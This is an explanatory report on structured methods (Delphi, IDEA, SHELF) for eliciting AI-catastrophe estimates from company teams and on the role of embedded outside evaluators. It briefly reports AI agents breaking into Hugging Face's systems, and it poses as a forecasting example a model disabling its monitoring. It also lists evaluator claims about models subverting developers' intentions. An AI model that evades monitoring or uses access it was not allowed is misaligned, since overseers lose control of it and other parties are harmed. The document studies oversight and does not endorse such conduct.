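No pooling formula can fix estimates that people gave hastily, under pressure or in answer to different questions. Researchers in other fields have developed protocols to prevent these problems when collecting experts' estimates, and a company could adapt one for its safety and capabilities teams.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a question privately and give their reasons. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds. The experts don't have to meet, so nobody has to contradict a superior in person, but they also can't question each other directly.

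IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) explains that participants first research the question and write down a private estimate. They then compare estimates, clarify what the question means and challenge each other's evidence. Afterwards each person makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates with a formula, without requiring participants to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, an IDEA exercise to identify emerging issues in that field, the organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, to limit peer pressure.

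The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. It also starts with private judgements, but it ends with a single judgement that the whole group accepts. A facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing everyone's judgements and hearing the discussion. An engineer who still believes 1% could accept that such an observer would say 6%, much as the seismic committee's experts could describe their community's view without adopting it. However, readers can't tell from the result whether the group settled on 6% because of the arguments or because a manager wanted a low figure.

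IDEA is probably the best starting point for two teams that distrust each other, since it lets them argue without requiring them to agree.

### Whether a second round helps

Hemming's team tested IDEA in 2016 with questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count on one reef. The answers to 13 of the 14 questions became known within months. Of the 76 people who began, 58 finished both rounds, working by email in eight groups.

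Forty-four people changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups improved, and the median group's error score fell by about 13%. Participants also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The median group's ranges did so for 69% of questions in the first round and 77% in the second.

Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes. One participant had put the starfish density at 60 per survey tow, but realised during the discussion that this was wrong and changed it to 0.6, which was closer to the true figure of 0.14.

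The gains were modest, however. When individuals changed a best estimate, the new estimate was typically closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but the groups' combined estimates improved only 52% of the time. The trial also had no control group of people who reconsidered their estimates without feedback, so it can't show that the discussion caused the improvement.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used IDEA to elicit probabilities, which is closer to what a company needs. Twenty-five people in five groups estimated how likely each of 25 published findings in social and behavioural science was to hold up when other researchers repeated the study. They were on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings. Earlier studies with simple surveys or prediction markets had scored between 58% and 86% on other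 findings in psychology, economics and social science, so the 84% doesn't show that IDEA beats a simple survey. People who gave a wider range of reasons were more accurate, which is an argument for asking staff to write theirs down.

There are no outcomes against which to check second-round estimates of AI catastrophe. Discussion hardly moved the medians in FRI's tournament. In a smaller project that FRI ran later, sceptics and worried participants debated AI risk and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates, but they also ended far apart, with medians of 0.12% and 20%. A second round should remove misunderstandings and spread evidence, but it may well leave most of the gap between the two teams.

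### MIT's study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at MIT, used the Delphi method to assess AI risks. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. In the second and third rounds, they saw the panel's earlier answers and reasons with names removed.

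The experts' mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 AI risks, assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" safeguards.

These are not estimates of existential risk, because a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths counted as catastrophic. FRI's expert panel used a far higher threshold and gave a median of 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. The 18 figures also can't be added up. If one person gave exactly 10% to each of the 18 risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, and 10% if they could only happen together.

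The form may have raised the estimates of catastrophe, because people tend to split probability evenly across the options, which would pull each of the five levels of harm towards 20%. Even with safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, as one would expect if this bias were at work. The researchers didn't vary the number of levels, so the size of any effect is unknown. They also described "pragmatic" safeguards only briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

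The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and the researchers say that Delphi exposed these disagreements without resolving them. The study doesn't show how safety and capabilities teams compare. MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes a panel that included risk managers from large companies, staff of government AI safety institutes, professors and policymakers.

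### Nine steps for a company

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) lists four roles: a problem owner who needs the answer, a coordinator, a facilitator and an analyst. In an AI company, a senior manager can be the problem owner, but the facilitator and the analyst should belong to neither team. The procedure has nine steps.

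1. Write down the event, the period and the conditions. Ask one person from each team to explain the question back, because a difference in reading can look like a difference in belief.
2. Collect private estimates and reasons before any discussion or briefing. People anchor on what they see first, so Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background data until the discussion. Invite everyone who understands the question, since neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy in the reef trial.
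3. Ask for the total, then for the probability of each step towards it. The total alone can't show where the teams disagree.
4. Show everyone the results by team, without names. Staff can then see whether the main disagreement is between the teams or within them.
5. Discuss the step that contributes most to the gap, in mixed groups of five to nine. Groups of that size did as well in the reef trial as all 58 people combined. Each side should begin with the best evidence against its own figure, the exercise that narrowed the gap in the lawsuit experiments.
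6. Collect a second private estimate, so that people can change their minds without conceding in public, or keep their view without defending it.
7. Publish both teams' ranges, any pooled figure with its formula, and the main reasons of people who disagree with it. Otherwise readers may take the pooled figure for a consensus.
8. Name events that could happen within a year or two, and record how each team would change its estimate if they did or didn't. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.
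9. Repeat the exercise on fixed dates. If managers choose the date, they can wait for a quiet month. News can also move the answers, as it seems to have done in the reef trial when reports of coral bleaching appeared between the rounds.

Jiang and colleagues expect preparation to take two weeks to four months and the elicitation itself to take two to six weeks, so a company could do this once a year. The published results might look like this invented example.

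| | Safety team | Capabilities team |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20 | 80 |
| Gave an estimate | 17 | 58 |
| Answered "I have no estimate" | 2 | 12 |
| First median | 20% | 1% |
| Second median | 15% | 2% |
| Middle half of second estimates | 8% to 30% | 0.3% to 5% |

The ratio between the teams' odds has fallen from about 25 to about 9. With equal weight for each team, the linear pool of the second medians is 8.5% and the logarithmic pool is 5.7%.

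For the eighth step, suppose the chosen event is a model disabling its monitoring during ordinary internal use within the next year. Each team estimates how likely this would be in a world heading for catastrophe and in a safe one. The other rows follow from those estimates and the second medians.

| | Safety team | Capabilities team |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event if the world is heading for catastrophe | 60% | 30% |
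| Chance of the event if it isn't | 20% | 20% |
| Overall forecast for the event | 26% | 20% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if the event happens | 35% | 3% |
| Estimate of catastrophe if it doesn't | 8% | 1.8% |

The event would matter a great deal to the safety team and very little to the capabilities team. It would also be a poor test of which team understands the models better, because the teams' forecasts, 26% and 20%, are close. The company should therefore add events on which the forecasts differ widely. It needs many of them, because Wintle's team found that a person's accuracy score is unstable with fewer than 20 yes-or-no questions.

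No one has shown that any step in this procedure makes estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate. Researchers have tried some of the steps on AI risk, and the case for the rest comes mainly from other fields.

| Step | Experience with AI risk | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed wording | AI Impacts' answers changed with the wording | Discussion corrected misreadings in the reef trial |
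| Private estimates first | FRI and MIT did this, without a comparison group | People read evidence differently once they have a role |
| Total and parts | Good Judgment asked superforecasters to compare the two | Listing parts can raise estimates |
| Anonymous results by team | MIT showed anonymous results, but not by team | Organisers use anonymity to limit peer pressure |
| Discussing the largest gap | FRI's debates looked for cruxes, but the groups stayed far apart | Listing weaknesses narrowed gaps in mock lawsuits |
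| Second private estimate | Medians hardly moved in FRI's tournament | Modest gains in the reef trial |
| Publishing ranges and dissent | FRI published both groups' medians | The seismic committee favoured showing the range of informed views |
| Near-term events | Short-run accuracy had no visible relation to estimates of extinction | Forecasters build records where outcomes come often |
| Fixed dates | FRI surveys its expert panel repeatedly | Economists do the same for expected inflation |

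A company could fill one of the gaps itself by letting a random half of its discussion groups see the other estimates and talk, and asking the rest only to think again. If the first half improved more on the near-term events, the company would have evidence, which the reef trial couldn't provide, that sharing and discussing estimates helps more than thinking again.

### Anonymity and pressure

In a small team, people can work out individual answers even when names are left out. Suppose a team of six publishes a mean of 10%, one member leaves, and the remaining five repeat their answers and publish a mean of 3%. Anyone can calculate that the person who left had answered 45% (6 × 10% − 5 × 3%). Publishing the full range is worse, because it reveals the most extreme answer directly. The company can publish only the median and the range of the middle half of answers, and combine any team of fewer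 than about ten with a similar one. Colleagues may recognise someone's writing style, so the facilitator should paraphrase the dissenting reasons.

Managers can silence people by being in the room, so anyone who sets participants' pay or decides on the next training run should give an estimate but stay out of their discussion groups. The same applies to less obvious observers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies and outside evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, as one way to protect trade secrets. An engineer would probably be less candid about extinction in front of such an observer.

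Lawyers may object to collecting these estimates at all. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The other side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents, and a spreadsheet in which the safety team puts extinction at 15% would be an obvious request. A company might therefore collect nothing, or run the survey through its lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential, which could also hide the results from outside evaluators. It is better to agree before the first round what the company will keep and for how long, since destroying answers once a lawsuit has begun can be illegal.

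The group may also feel pressure to agree on a convenient number. If the board requires an expensive safeguard whenever the estimated risk is above 5%, a figure of 4% will suit many people. SHELF is the most vulnerable to this pressure because it ends in an agreed figure, but a company that uses it can check for the problem by collecting private estimates immediately before and after the group agrees. If the private median is 8% both times and the agreed figure is 4%, the group should explain the difference.

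### What outside evaluators can correct

An outside organisation could run the survey, keep the raw answers and confirm that the company published them fairly. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators' assignments reported since then cover models, safeguards and incidents, and none appears to include a survey of staff estimates.

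Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would best suit such a procedure. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have had office space and access to internal systems since October. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. But legally privileged material is off limits, so METR might never see a survey that Anthropic had conducted through its lawyers.

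Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom or closer ties to the company. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs approval to publish. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for evaluation work and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

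OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

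Apollo's terms would make it hard to publish staff estimates. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo couldn't independently establish that an engineer privately puts the risk at 20%, so OpenAI could keep that figure out of a report by declining to confirm it, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined.

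Staff must also feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, a survey at OpenAI would get less candid answers, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

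Even an evaluator with full access couldn't say whether 1% or 20% is correct, because the company has no record of past extinctions to check the estimates against. Evaluators also have biases, since people who choose such work may already be worried about AI, and the company chooses which of them to admit. They may also be short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers spent only six days on site investigating OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

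Evaluators can be more useful as judges of near-term forecasts. Apollo plans to spend four months assessing four claims about OpenAI's models:

- training did not reward them for subverting their developers' intentions
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour
- the models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

OpenAI's safety and capabilities teams could each estimate the probability that Apollo will uphold each claim, and keep their estimates sealed until the reports appear. Apollo would judge the claims, so neither team would be scoring its own forecasts.
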